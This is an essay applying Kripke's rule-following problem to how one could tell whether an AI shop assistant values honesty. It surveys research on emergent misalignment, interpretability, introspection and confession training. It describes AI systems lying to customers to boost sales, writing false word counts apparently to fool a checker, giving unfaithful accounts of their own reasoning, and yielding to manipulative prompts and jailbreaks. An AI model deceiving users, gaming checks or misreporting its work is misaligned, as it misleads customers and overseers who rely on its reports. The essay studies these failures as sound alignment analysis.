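James Shaw defends a version of Lewis's answer without the metaphysics. He thinks that "plus" means addition because addition is the most regular and uniform continuation of the clearly good applications, in the everyday senses of those words. This version is easier to apply to a shop assistant, since nobody needs a theory of natural properties to see that quonesty has an odd exception. But Shaw starts from the clearly good applications, so the assessor would have to decide whether the ten lies about clearance items are among them, and that depends on which rule the assistant has in mind.

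Simplicity also isn't enough to choose between all of her rules. It counts against quonesty, but the refund rule is as short as honesty and has no exceptions. Most people understand honesty to have exceptions for fiction and perhaps for surprise parties, so the simplest rule that fits the record may not be one that a thoughtful person would hold.

### What training finds simple

Developers can build a preference for simplicity into a neural network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a very small model on modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The model's clock had 113 hours, so 55 + 71 made 13.

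At first the model memorised its examples, getting nearly all of them right but failing on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent. By then it had learned a general method that represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. It learned this method consistently only when the researchers added a penalty for large weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A memorised table and the general method fit the examples equally well, as quus and plus fit the woman's past sums, but the penalty favoured the general method.

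This gives some reason to hope that training on honest answers produces honesty. A model pushed toward simple rules might learn to always tell the truth, rather than to tell it with exceptions. But the simplest rule for a network may not be the simplest for people. The small model, for example, added by using sines and cosines at five frequencies, which is not how people are taught to add.

A preference for general rules can also do harm. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, the rule "give harmful answers about code and good answers about everything else" has an exception, as quonesty does, while "give harmful answers" has none. According to Li and colleagues, Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in 2026 that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to the task. If this is right, the preference for general rules that makes quonesty unlikely in a well-trained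 model also makes a general harmful tendency likely in a badly trained one.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a result that fits this. It tested 29 schedules for how quickly a model changes during training, and none let the model learn the narrow task as well or better while staying better behaved elsewhere. The evidence is limited because every test used the same model and the same kind of harmful data. Other changes to training might still separate learning the task from behaving badly elsewhere.

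Li and colleagues disagree that one general tendency explains these cases. They rewrote training examples in a different format while keeping their content. For instance, a chatbot's remark that it likes out-of-tune recorder solos became a line of code that returns the same remark. Models trained on code versions were much less misaligned than models trained on advice or chat versions, and changing the format cut misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. If training simply found the most general rule in the content, the format shouldn't have mattered so much.

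Researchers also looked for the tendency inside the models. Earlier work had found that models trained on different harmful datasets shift in nearly the same internal direction, which suggested a common cause. Researchers score the similarity of two directions, with 1 meaning that they coincide and 0 that they are unrelated. In one model, Li and colleagues found an average score of 0.77 between training on bad medical advice and training on risky financial advice, but −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned. Rao and colleagues likewise found only limited evidence of a stable internal mark of misalignment.

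Training seems to favour some continuations over others, so the list of likely rules is much shorter than the list of possible ones. But which continuations it favours depends on the model and on details such as format. An assessor who ranks rules by how simple they sound in English may therefore get the order wrong.

### Kripke on machines

If the assistant's behaviour fits both honesty and quonesty, the remaining option is to look in its internal workings for a check on the price of the order, which might distinguish the two.

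Kripke considers a similar reply on the woman's behalf. She might say that she works like a calculating machine, whose construction settles which function it computes. He first asks what she means by the machine. If she means its program, written out on paper, the sceptic can ask why the program's symbols should have their usual interpretation. If she means the physical object, it is finite, and some numbers are too long to enter into it.

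The physical machine can also malfunction, since its gears can slip or its wires can melt. Suppose a calculator shows 5 when someone enters 68 + 57. It might be a broken adding machine or a quadding machine that is working correctly, and its parts move the same way in either case. People normally decide which it is by asking what the designer intended, but Kripke points out that the machine alone then no longer determines the answer.

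Applying this argument to language models is more complicated because nobody designed their individual parts, whereas a calculator's designer knows what each part is for. Training adjusted the model's parts until the outputs were good enough. Developers do have intentions for the model as a whole, and Anthropic has published its own, so we could describe a lie as a malfunction by the developer's standard. But that wouldn't tell us whether the model has the same standard.

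Kripke's point still leaves inspection useful, because it can reveal dispositions that tests have missed. If an engineer finds a part of the assistant that responds to prices above £500 and makes lies more likely, the shop should be worried, whatever the part is for. The remaining question is whether inspection can also identify the rule.

### Several explanations of one network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which procedure a network carries out and which of its parts are responsible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's standards lead to a single answer. They chose networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inner layers of three units each and computes "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

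They first looked for parts of the network that could do the whole job alone, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each part as a sequence of simple logical steps, and found about 536 consistent interpretations per part on average, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different procedures for "exclusive or" and checking whether the network's internal states matched the steps of either. They tested this by altering a state inside the network and seeing whether the output changed as the procedure predicted. Both procedures passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

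Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the inner layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might be different. The direction of any difference is hard to guess, because language models are both much larger and trained on far more tasks.

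The result also differs from Kripke's problem. Plus and quus give different answers for 68 + 57, but the rival explanations of the small network all give the same output for every pair of inputs and differ only in how they say the network computes it. If the assessor just wants to predict whether the assistant will lie, she doesn't need to choose between such rivals, and Méloux and colleagues mention that one could reasonably require only that an explanation allow prediction and control. But whether the assistant is following a rule or only conforming to it depends partly on how its behaviour comes about, so to settle that she would need to know which explanation is right.

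Researchers face a version of Kripke's problem when they label the parts they find in a model. A team at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that appears when the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. As Beckmann and Queloz point out, such a pattern could instead stand for bridges, or for famous landmarks. The team checked that it was strongest only for that bridge. They also amplified it, and the model began bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to unrelated questions, such as which McDonald's food has the most calories. These checks are good evidence for the label, but they are finite, and someone who found an "honesty" pattern in the shop assistant would still have to ask whether it stood for honesty or for what customers can find out.

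### How a model adds

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of components estimates the answer at roughly 92. In parallel, another set works out that the last digit is 5, using what amounts to a memorised entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9. Combining the two gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, not the one the researchers had traced. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions of it, but had to learn to add without such help.

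Beckmann and Queloz think that combinations like this are normal for language models, which often solve a problem with many rough methods at once where a person would look for a single good method. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a different account of three mid-sized models. They found that these models represent numbers as points on a helix, and propose that the models add by turning the helix, much as you add hours on a clock. Beckmann and Queloz combine both findings into one account, in which some components track the size of a sum and others track its remainders.

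None of this shows that Claude doesn't add. People who are quick at arithmetic also use estimates and remembered facts, and many would describe the school method if asked. But it does make a model's explanations of its own behavior weaker evidence. If the assessor asks the shop assistant why it told a customer the truth, and it answers that honesty matters to it, the answer may come from the way people explain honest acts and have little to do with what produced this one. We can infer from the tracing that a fluent and plausible report may be wrong, and that the model may give no sign of it. We can't infer that such reports are usually wrong, because the tracing covered a single short sum and captured only part of the model's computation.

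A model can also contain a correct method and fail to act on it. Beckmann and Queloz describe research that found some components of a model process the form of a logical argument correctly, while others respond to whether its premises are believable. The second group can outweigh the first, so that the model rejects a valid argument because it includes an absurd claim about apples. The shop assistant might be similar, with some components that favour true answers and others that favour sales. An engineer who found both would understand the ten lies much better, but she would still have to decide whether to count them as failures to be honest or as successful selling.

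## Step 3. Decide what would make a deviation a mistake

An engineer who knew exactly what caused the shop assistant to tell its ten lies would still need a standard to call them mistakes. Neither the record nor the assistant's dispositions seem able to provide one, because of what philosophers call the error problem.

### The adder who forgets to carry

Smith never carries when she adds. For 19 + 19, she adds the nines to get 18, writes the 8, forgets the 1, adds the two ones and answers 28. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that we want to say 28 is wrong given what she herself means by "+". But if her dispositions determine what she means, then she means a function that works like addition without carrying, and 28 is the correct answer, not a mistake.

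The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two senses in which an answer can be wrong. In the arithmetical sense, 28 is wrong because it isn't the sum of 19 and 19, which nobody disputes. In the "meta-linguistic" sense, it is wrong only if it conflicts with what Smith means by "+". The same distinction applies to the ten lies. The assistant said that a clearance item was the last one left, and this was false. The dispute is about whether saying so broke any rule that the assistant follows.

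The rule "Be honest except in cases like these ten" fits all 1,000 conversations, while "Be honest" fits 990. An assessor who goes by fit alone will choose the rule with the exception, and by that rule the assistant made no mistakes. Further testing won't help, because she can add another exception for every new lie. Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, makes the same point about a single slip. Someone who once answers 9 to 2 + 2 has given the correct value of some function, and the sceptic can ask why they didn't mean that function on that occasion.

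A statistician might still prefer the simpler rule and treat the ten lies as noise, which may well be the best way to predict what the assistant will do next. But calling the lies noise doesn't show that they were mistakes. It only means that they depart from a pattern, as the commuter did by taking a different seat on Thursday.

People can make slips without changing their rules. A woman who forgets to carry a digit when she is tired still means addition, which is why her answer is wrong. So the standard has to be in place before anyone can identify the mistake. An assistant's standard might come from how it works under normal conditions, from a document its developer wrote, or from the assistant itself.

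### Normal conditions

A common excuse for a mistake is that something got in the way. The philosopher Jared Warren built this idea into a dispositional theory in 2020. According to Berg's summary, Warren thinks that someone means addition by "+" if she is disposed to answer with the sum and her disposition meets these conditions:

- **Normal:** it holds in situations where nothing inside or outside her interferes with her general cognitive functioning.
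- **General:** she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of those situations.
- **Stable:** as she makes more attempts, the ratio of other answers to sums approaches zero.

If she answers 28 when drunk, that is a mistake, because she would answer 38 when sober. The theory has more difficulty explaining why Smith is mistaken, because she forgets to carry even when sober. Berg describes a similar case, a man who can't tell elms from beeches and calls them all "elms". He knows that they are different trees and that the word names only one of them. Yet Warren's conditions imply that he means "elm or beech" by "elm", and so has never misused the word.

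It is also hard to say what counts as interference without assuming the rule. Smith would give different answers without oxygen, but nobody thinks oxygen interferes with her arithmetic. Warren replies that human cognition evolved and developed in the presence of oxygen, so oxygen is part of the normal situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a more general objection. A person who reliably answers with the sum might mean addition and be answering correctly, or might mean one of infinitely many other functions and be making mistakes. It is hard to see how a description of normal situations could rule out all those other functions without stating that she means addition.

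Berg gives an example that the stability condition fails to rule out. Suppose someone's rule is to quadd on every prime-numbered attempt and to add on all the others. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, with 25 in the first 100 numbers, 168 in the first 1,000 and 78,498 in the first million. The share of attempts on which this rule differs from addition therefore approaches zero, and a person who always gives the sum satisfies the condition for both rules.

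Warren accepts that some errors may occur even in normal situations. Berg asks what standard such an error would violate, since on Warren's theory the speaker's dispositions in those situations set the standard. He thinks Warren is trying to eliminate errors when the problem is to explain what makes something an error. This seems right to me, and I think it applies to the shop too, because filtering out bad conditions presupposes an idea of what the assistant should do in good ones.

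Sampling is the obvious candidate for interference in a language model. Suppose the assistant has a fixed 1 percent chance of lying in each conversation. Sampling produces its true answers as well as its lies, so it is more like oxygen than like drink. That counts against treating the most probable answer as the assistant's real one and the random draw as interference. Applied strictly, the stability condition would even imply that this assistant doesn't follow honesty at all, since the ratio of lies to true answers settles at 1 to 99 and never approaches zero. The assessor could instead run each conversation five times and count the majority answer as the assistant's. The majority answer would then be a lie only about once in 100,000 conversations. This is a reasonable choice for her to make, but the probabilities don't require it.

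Repeated runs are still useful. If she replays each of the ten conversations 100 times, an assistant with a flat 1 percent chance of lying will lie in about ten of the 1,000 replays, while one that always lies about clearance stock will lie in all 1,000. Lying is how the second assistant normally behaves. Warren's appeal to history doesn't help either, because the model's counterpart of evolution is its training. If the developers rewarded sales, and some of the rewarded answers invented a shortage, that training favoured the lie.

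Manipulative prompts look more like drink, which interferes with a person's judgment. A reseller might claim to be the shop's marketing director and have the assistant write a listing that calls a leaky coat waterproof. The shop would probably say that the prompt had interfered with an honest system. But every prompt changes the model's probabilities, so the assessor needs a way to tell interference from information. If she defines interference as text that makes the assistant depart from honesty, she assumes the rule she is trying to establish. If she defines it as text unlike anything in ordinary use, she excuses lies in every unusual situation, even though a value should apply in those situations too.

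### A written standard

A developer can also write the standard down. Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI published an updated version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, in October. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. But both companies want judgement as well as obedience. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

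The new Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), an honest and transparent model tells the truth about its knowledge, its actions and its doubts. The ten lies are mistakes by that standard, since the assistant had the stock list.

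A document also avoids the error problem, because its content doesn't depend on what the model is disposed to do. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in October that its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec. The models couldn't fall short of a standard set by their own dispositions.

But someone has to interpret the document. In section 201 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein sets out the paradox that no rule could determine what to do, because "every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule". Every course of action can also be made out to conflict with it, so there would be neither accord nor conflict.

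For instance, someone defending the assistant could say that "the last one left" meant the last one on that page of the website, or that the requirement to be truthful about what the model knows covers the goods but not their quantity. OpenAI could add a sentence to exclude these readings, but the defender could reinterpret that sentence too, just as Kripke's sceptic reinterpreted "count". The updated Spec contains a good deal of guidance on interpretation, including a passage Mowshowitz quotes that warns against following instructions only literally and against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. OpenAI applies this to the Spec itself. The guidance is sensible, but the defender could reinterpret it as well.

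Examples have the same limits here as in the arithmetic lesson. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Such examples don't help it choose between readings that agree about the easy cases.

McDowell thinks the paradox depends on the mistaken idea that grasping a rule always requires interpreting it. On his view, a competent reader can just see that the ten lies break the rule, and the shop would certainly dismiss the defender's argument quickly. The practical question is how often competent readers disagree.

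In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied this with language models as the readers. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a manager about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models answered the requests, and their answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

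The researchers then had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models complied with the company's 2025 Spec. Claude flagged 48.1 percent as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 percent of the answers. Random flagging at the same overall rate would have produced about 52 percent agreement, so the judges were roughly two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The figures imply that the three judges were not unanimous on about 42 percent of the answers.

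Zhang and colleagues checked examples of these disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the Spec rather than to oversights. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model wrote one that contained nothing false. o3 judged that this complied, but Claude judged that leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. The shop could face the same question if its assistant described a coat accurately but didn't mention that it leaks.

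Sometimes the document's principles conflict. Zhang and colleagues found cases in which refusing would violate the principle of assuming the user's best intentions, while helping would violate a safety principle. By majority verdict, all five OpenAI models tested failed on 1.1 percent of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1 percent of requests where their answers differed strongly.

These numbers show that a written standard can settle the ten lies and still leave many other cases open. They don't measure how often the Spec leaves ordinary conversations undecided, because the researchers designed the requests to be hard. OpenAI has also since replaced the version they tested.

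Laws have the same weakness. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) describe how legal systems limit it through precedent, appeals and agencies that turn vague statutes into precise regulations, and argue that AI training lacks comparable safeguards. In one of their examples, GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. When it was told of a deadly virus outbreak outside, it locked a couple in the lift for their safety. It later let them out, reasoning that keeping them there would do more harm than good.

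Training can build such readings into a model. In constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model criticises and compares answers in light of written principles, and developers use its verdicts as training data. If it takes "harm" to mean physical injury in one verdict and hurt feelings in the next, the training data will apply conflicting standards. Rewriting ambiguous rules and specifying how to interpret them helped He and colleagues get more consistent verdicts from a panel of models. Greater consistency is useful, but consistent verdicts can still rest on a bad reading of a rule.

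Even a perfectly clear document would make the ten lies count as mistakes only by the standard of whoever wrote or adopted it. A driver who doesn't know the speed limit can break it, and the police can fine him, but he hasn't failed by any standard of his own.

### Whether correctness implies an "ought"

The lies would be the assistant's own mistakes only if they went against a standard that it applies to itself. Step 4 covers the evidence that models apply standards to themselves. Philosophers disagree about whether such a standard has to involve an "ought" or only has to make some responses correct and others incorrect.

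The dispute grew out of Kripke's normativity problem. If a woman means addition by "plus", a dispositionalist can predict that she will answer 125 to 68 + 57. For Kripke, though, what matters is that she *should* answer 125 if she intends to keep to what she meant. When she is tired or miscalculates, she may not be disposed to answer as she should.

Daniel Whiting also thinks that meaning is normative. On his account, a word's meaning permits people to apply it correctly and obliges them not to apply it incorrectly, although other considerations can override both. Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss accept that words have conditions of correct use but deny that these conditions prescribe anything. As Berg explains, Hattiangadi distinguishes what is normative from what is merely "norm-relative". A fairground ride with a minimum height of 1.2 metres sets a standard that a child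 of 1.1 metres doesn't meet, but she hasn't done anything she shouldn't have.

If Kripke and Whiting are right, and values resemble meanings in this respect, the content of honesty includes an ought. A full list of the assistant's dispositions would omit that ought, a serious problem for the surface-account of valuing. If Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss are right, honesty as a standard only sorts statements into honest and dishonest ones. The assistant could sort them perfectly without holding itself to the result, and the ought would have to come from somewhere else, such as its caring about honesty.

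The critics' view seems to fit values better. A good con artist knows which of his statements are dishonest, so knowing what honesty requires isn't enough to make honesty his standard. Kripke himself says that the woman should answer 125 *if* she intends to accord with her past meaning, so a critic can say that the "ought" comes from her intention. An assistant that correctly labels its ten statements as lies has therefore shown only that it can recognize lies.

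Dispositionalism still faces the error problem, whichever side is right about the ought. Berg assumes only that some uses are correct and others incorrect, and argues that a speaker's dispositions can't explain even that.

### Shallow dispositions

Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, doubts that fine-tuning gives a model any standard it can apply in this way. He argues that fine-tuning reinforces shallow dispositions to respond to certain prompts in certain ways, and doesn't produce a capacity to reason about norms. He deliberately leaves open what it would take for a model to have moral values.

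His argument is about conflicts between norms. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims can clash. People face clashes too, as in the philosopher W. D. Ross's example of someone who can prevent a serious accident only by breaking a promise. She has a reason to keep her word and a stronger reason to prevent the accident, and by weighing them she can work out what she ought to do overall. Millière thinks an ordinary language model does nothing comparable, and that its response depends on which trained disposition the prompt's wording activates most strongly.

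Much of his evidence comes from manipulative prompts that present a harmful request as a way to help someone, such as a student practising for a debate. He also cites research that found safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. The research also found that further training on a few malicious examples, or even on harmless ones, can bring the unwanted behaviour back.

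Models that reason before they answer can still be manipulated into producing harmful material. Millière found that DeepSeek R1 sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning and then complied. In other cases it wrote out the harmful material in its reasoning and then refused in its final answer. OpenAI's o1 resisted manipulation better than the older GPT-4o on one benchmark, but 28 percent of attacks that used the most effective techniques still succeeded against it.

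One objection is that people also fall for manipulation, as when an employee gives a password to a caller who pretends to be a colleague with an urgent deadline. Millière replies that people usually resist better because they can stop and deliberate, and that they tend to fail when they are rushed or overloaded, which models are not. This explains why models fail more often than people, but the employee may still hold herself to a standard of confidentiality. Likewise, a model's failures under manipulation don't by themselves show that it has no standard. The R1 cases are stronger evidence that a standard is missing, because the relevant consideration appeared in the model's reasoning but seemed to make little difference to its answer.

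Much stronger models have since replaced R1 and o1, so attack success rates on the older models are a poor guide to systems of late 2026. Better general reasoning may not be enough, since attacks succeeded on R1 even though it was among the best reasoners of its time. Training aimed directly at the problem looks more promising. Millière points to OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. With o1, this reduced both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals.

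The evidence from 2026 is less direct. Dubiński and colleagues found that a note about preparing class materials brought out misaligned answers in GPT-4.1, which is the kind of dependence on wording that Millière describes. But they had trained the model on flawed code, and GPT-4.1 doesn't reason at length before answering. OpenAI said in October that it was exploring new training methods to help models internalise the Spec's principles. That suggests the company doesn't consider the problem solved, though it had revised the Spec the same day, and any model would lag behind a document that new. Neither result tests whether a current reasoning model weighs one norm against another.

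The assessor could use Millière's criteria to test the shop assistant. A system that deliberates should notice when norms conflict, judge how much each matters in the situation, resolve the conflict on principle and act accordingly. The assessor could keep the coat, the stock list and the customer's question the same, and vary only the tone of the shop's instructions, from a plain mention of the sales target to an anxious plea from the manager. If the plea alone changes a true answer to a false one, the assistant's reasoning about honesty probably doesn't determine its answers, even if that reasoning sounds thoughtful.

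## Step 4. Test whether the model treats its own deviations as mistakes

The proposal's first condition is that the holder of a value treats deviations as mistakes. Several philosophers use a similar condition to separate rules from habits. In a simple test of this condition, the assessor shows the shop assistant its own answers and counts the ones it objects to.

### Where the criterion comes from

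Peter Winch argued in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that the idea of following a rule is "logically inseparable" from the idea of making a mistake. Someone who has learned the name "Mount Everest" must be able to misuse it, for example by pointing at a different mountain. If anything they pointed at counted as Everest, they wouldn't be using the name for anything in particular.

Winch's condition requires only that a mistake be possible. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart added an account of what people do about mistakes. In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he compares a group whose members go to the cinema on Saturday nights with a group whose men bare their heads in church. Both behave regularly, but only the second has a rule. Its members criticise a man who keeps his hat on, and they think that keeping it on is a good reason for the criticism.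 The man usually agrees. At least some members also regard baring the head as a standard for the whole group. Hart calls this the internal aspect of the rule. Chess players similarly have views about how everyone, including themselves, should move the queen.

Hart denies that a feeling of compulsion is necessary or sufficient for a rule. This helps the assessor, who has no good way to find out whether the assistant feels anything. But his account is about groups, and self-criticism is the part that applies most easily to a single assistant. Step 6 covers criticism from others.

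But criticism doesn't always point to a rule. Kaplan (2021), in *In Defense of Hart’s Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules*, discusses a counterexample that G. J. Warnock raised in 1971. When a weak batter comes up in baseball, the fielders move closer, and players and fans think a fielder who stays back has done the wrong thing. Yet no rule of baseball tells him to move. Some of Hart's defenders reply that there is a rule, but not a rule of baseball. Either way, the shop assistant could criticise a lie in the way fans criticise a fielder. If its objection is that customers who find out will leave bad reviews, it is treating the lie as poor salesmanship. The assessor should therefore record the assistant's reasons as well as its objections.

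A person can also treat something as a mistake without being able to say which rule it breaks. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011), Ginsborg imagines a child who learned to count by twos just by listening to other people. The child says 42 after 40. When someone asks whether she should have said 43, she is puzzled and insists that 42 was right, even though she may not realise that each number is two more than the last.

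Ginsborg compares children like this with a parrot that has learned to say "green" when it sees something green. Even if its trainer used only inedible green things, the parrot will say "green" to a green apple, because it naturally extends the examples that way. A child who is learning to sort things by colour has a similar tendency, and Ginsborg thinks this tendency is enough to explain what the child does next. Unlike the parrot, though, the child takes her response to be appropriate. On this view, that attitude doesn't produce the correct responses, so nobody could detect it by counting how many responses are correct.

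Ginsborg admits she can't definitively rule out a more deflationary reading, on which the child merely feels something like pleasure at the prospect of an adult's approval. Critics also complain that she asserts the difference between the child and the parrot without explaining it. The deflationary reading is harder to dismiss for a language model, since fine-tuning often rewards the model for answers people approve of.

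### The flagging test

The assessor takes the ten lies and 100 of the truthful answers and shuffles them. She shows the assistant each answer in a new conversation, along with the customer's question and the stock list or product description it had at the time. She says that the assistant wrote the answer and asks whether it would change anything. She doesn't mention honesty, because even a con artist can pick out false statements on request. She also doesn't suggest that anything is wrong, because the assistant might just agree (see Step 5).

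Suppose it flags nine of the ten lies and three of the 100 truthful answers. A flag is then 30 times as likely on a lie as on a truthful answer, because 0.9 divided by 0.03 is 30. This figure is the likelihood ratio, and it would be 1 if the flags had nothing to do with lying. A second assistant also flags nine lies, but it flags 60 of the truthful answers as well:

| | Lies flagged | Truthful answers flagged | Likelihood ratio | Lies among all flags, if the rates hold for the whole record |
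|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 9 of 10 | 3 of 100 | 30 | 9 of about 39 |
| Second assistant | 9 of 10 | 60 of 100 | 1.5 | 9 of about 603 |

The two assistants object to lies about equally often, but the second objects to most of what it reads, so we can learn little about honesty from its objections. Even the first assistant would flag more truthful answers than lies across the 1,000 conversations (last column), because lies are rare. Some of those truthful answers may have other faults, such as rudeness, which is another reason to record what the assistant objects to.

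Ten lies are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but they are enough to tell the two assistants apart. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 10 to 90 for the first assistant and from about 1.2 to 1.9 for the second.

Flags also help narrow the list of rules from Step 1. An assistant that followed the refund rule, or the rule that allows lies customers can't discover, would have no reason to flag the ten lies. Honesty and quonesty both forbid those lies, so the test can't distinguish the two.

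To test the refund rule further, the assessor could use an honest but unprofitable answer, such as telling a customer that a clearance coat leaks. An assistant that followed the refund rule should treat this as a mistake. But the record contains no such answer, so she would have to write one herself and attribute it to the assistant. The assistant might then object because it didn't write the answer, regardless of its content.

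### Whether models know which words are theirs

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in October 2025), Lindsey tested whether models disown words that someone else inserted into their replies. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be a random word such as "bread", a technique called prefilling. Lindsey then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically answered that it was an accident.

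A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and noticing that "bread" doesn't fit, or by checking its earlier internal state to see what it had been about to say. To find out which, Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity that represents bread and added it while the model was processing the sentence, before the forced word. The text stayed the same. In the published example, Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted "bread" as intentional and made up an explanation for why the word had come to mind.

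The full experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and forced words. Lindsey compared three conditions: adding nothing, adding the matching concept, and adding the concept for a different word, to check that interference alone didn't cause the change. Opus 4.1 disowned the forced word significantly less often with the matching concept, provided Lindsey added it slightly over halfway through the model's layers. Adding the concept after the forced word had no such effect. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, though many other Claude models showed it to some degree.

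So the models' answers depended partly on their own earlier states, which an outside reader wouldn't have. This is encouraging for the flagging test. But "bread" was only an unintended word, and saying a word by accident doesn't break a standard the speaker holds. The ten lies could be intentional and still break a standard the assistant holds. If the assistant meant to say that the coat was the last one left, it would recognise the answer as intentional, and the assessor wants to know whether it would still object. The experiment also shows that a model can take responsibility for a word it didn't choose and give a false reason for it. Lindsey describes these introspective abilities as highly unreliable.

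In a related experiment by Lindsey, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed an added concept about 20 percent of the time when asked whether they detected one. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Vogel replicated this in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and Rivera and Africa trained a model to notice up to 95.5 percent of added concepts with no false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald found that models notice something odd but can't reliably identify the concept. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that the detection is accurate but questions whether the models represent their own states, since they may only react to an irregularity and then report it.

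The assistant might also flag a lie only because it is unusual for an assistant to write one, like the commuter who notices that she is in a different seat. The assessor can check this by adding truthful answers that are odd but harmless, such as a rhyming description of a coat. If the assistant flags these as often as the lies, and gives only their unusualness as the reason, it probably isn't applying a standard of honesty.

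In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) report the closest follow-up to the forced-word experiment. They asked models about matters of taste, such as whether they would choose indie games or blockbusters, and kept the questions that a model answered consistently across seven wordings. They then inserted text, presented as the model's own, that argued for the other choice, and asked the model whether someone else had written any of its earlier words. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 percent of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written itself. With stronger prompting, it detected 95 percent of one kind of insertion.

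When the inserted text was an earlier reply, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual choice without disowning the text 28 percent of the time, and disowned the text but went along with it 4 percent of the time. When the inserted text was the start of its current answer, the figures were 12 and 28 percent. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether the model disowned the text, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it went back to its usual choice. So what a model says about its past words does not reliably predict whether it will go along with them.

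The results were worse on records of programming tasks. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time, even about most of its own successes. In another experiment, Opus 4.5 disowned 88 percent of inserted replies that described serious misconduct, but Wang and colleagues had no examples of such misconduct by the model, so they couldn't tell how often it would have disowned its own.

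The assessor should count "I didn't write that" separately from "I shouldn't have written that", because denying authorship isn't self-criticism. If the assistant disowns its failures and claims its successes, as some models did in the programming records, it could flag all ten lies without treating any of them as its own mistake.

Models also respond to their own writing in ways they don't report. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens while it processes a text. In fine-tuned models, the spread was three to four times lower for their own text than for other text. The model they tested before fine-tuning showed almost no difference between its own text and other models' text. When the researchers asked models whether someone had prefilled an answer, the models often answered correctly, but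 they used a different mechanism that became active only just before they replied. The assistant's answer to the assessor might similarly come from a process that plays no part in its conversations with customers.

### Training a model to confess

Developers can also train a model to report its own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering a user, the model receives a request for a confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have satisfied, says whether it satisfied each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model being trained isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

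In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count was right, apparently to fool whoever checked the letter. In its confession, the model said it hadn't met the requirement.

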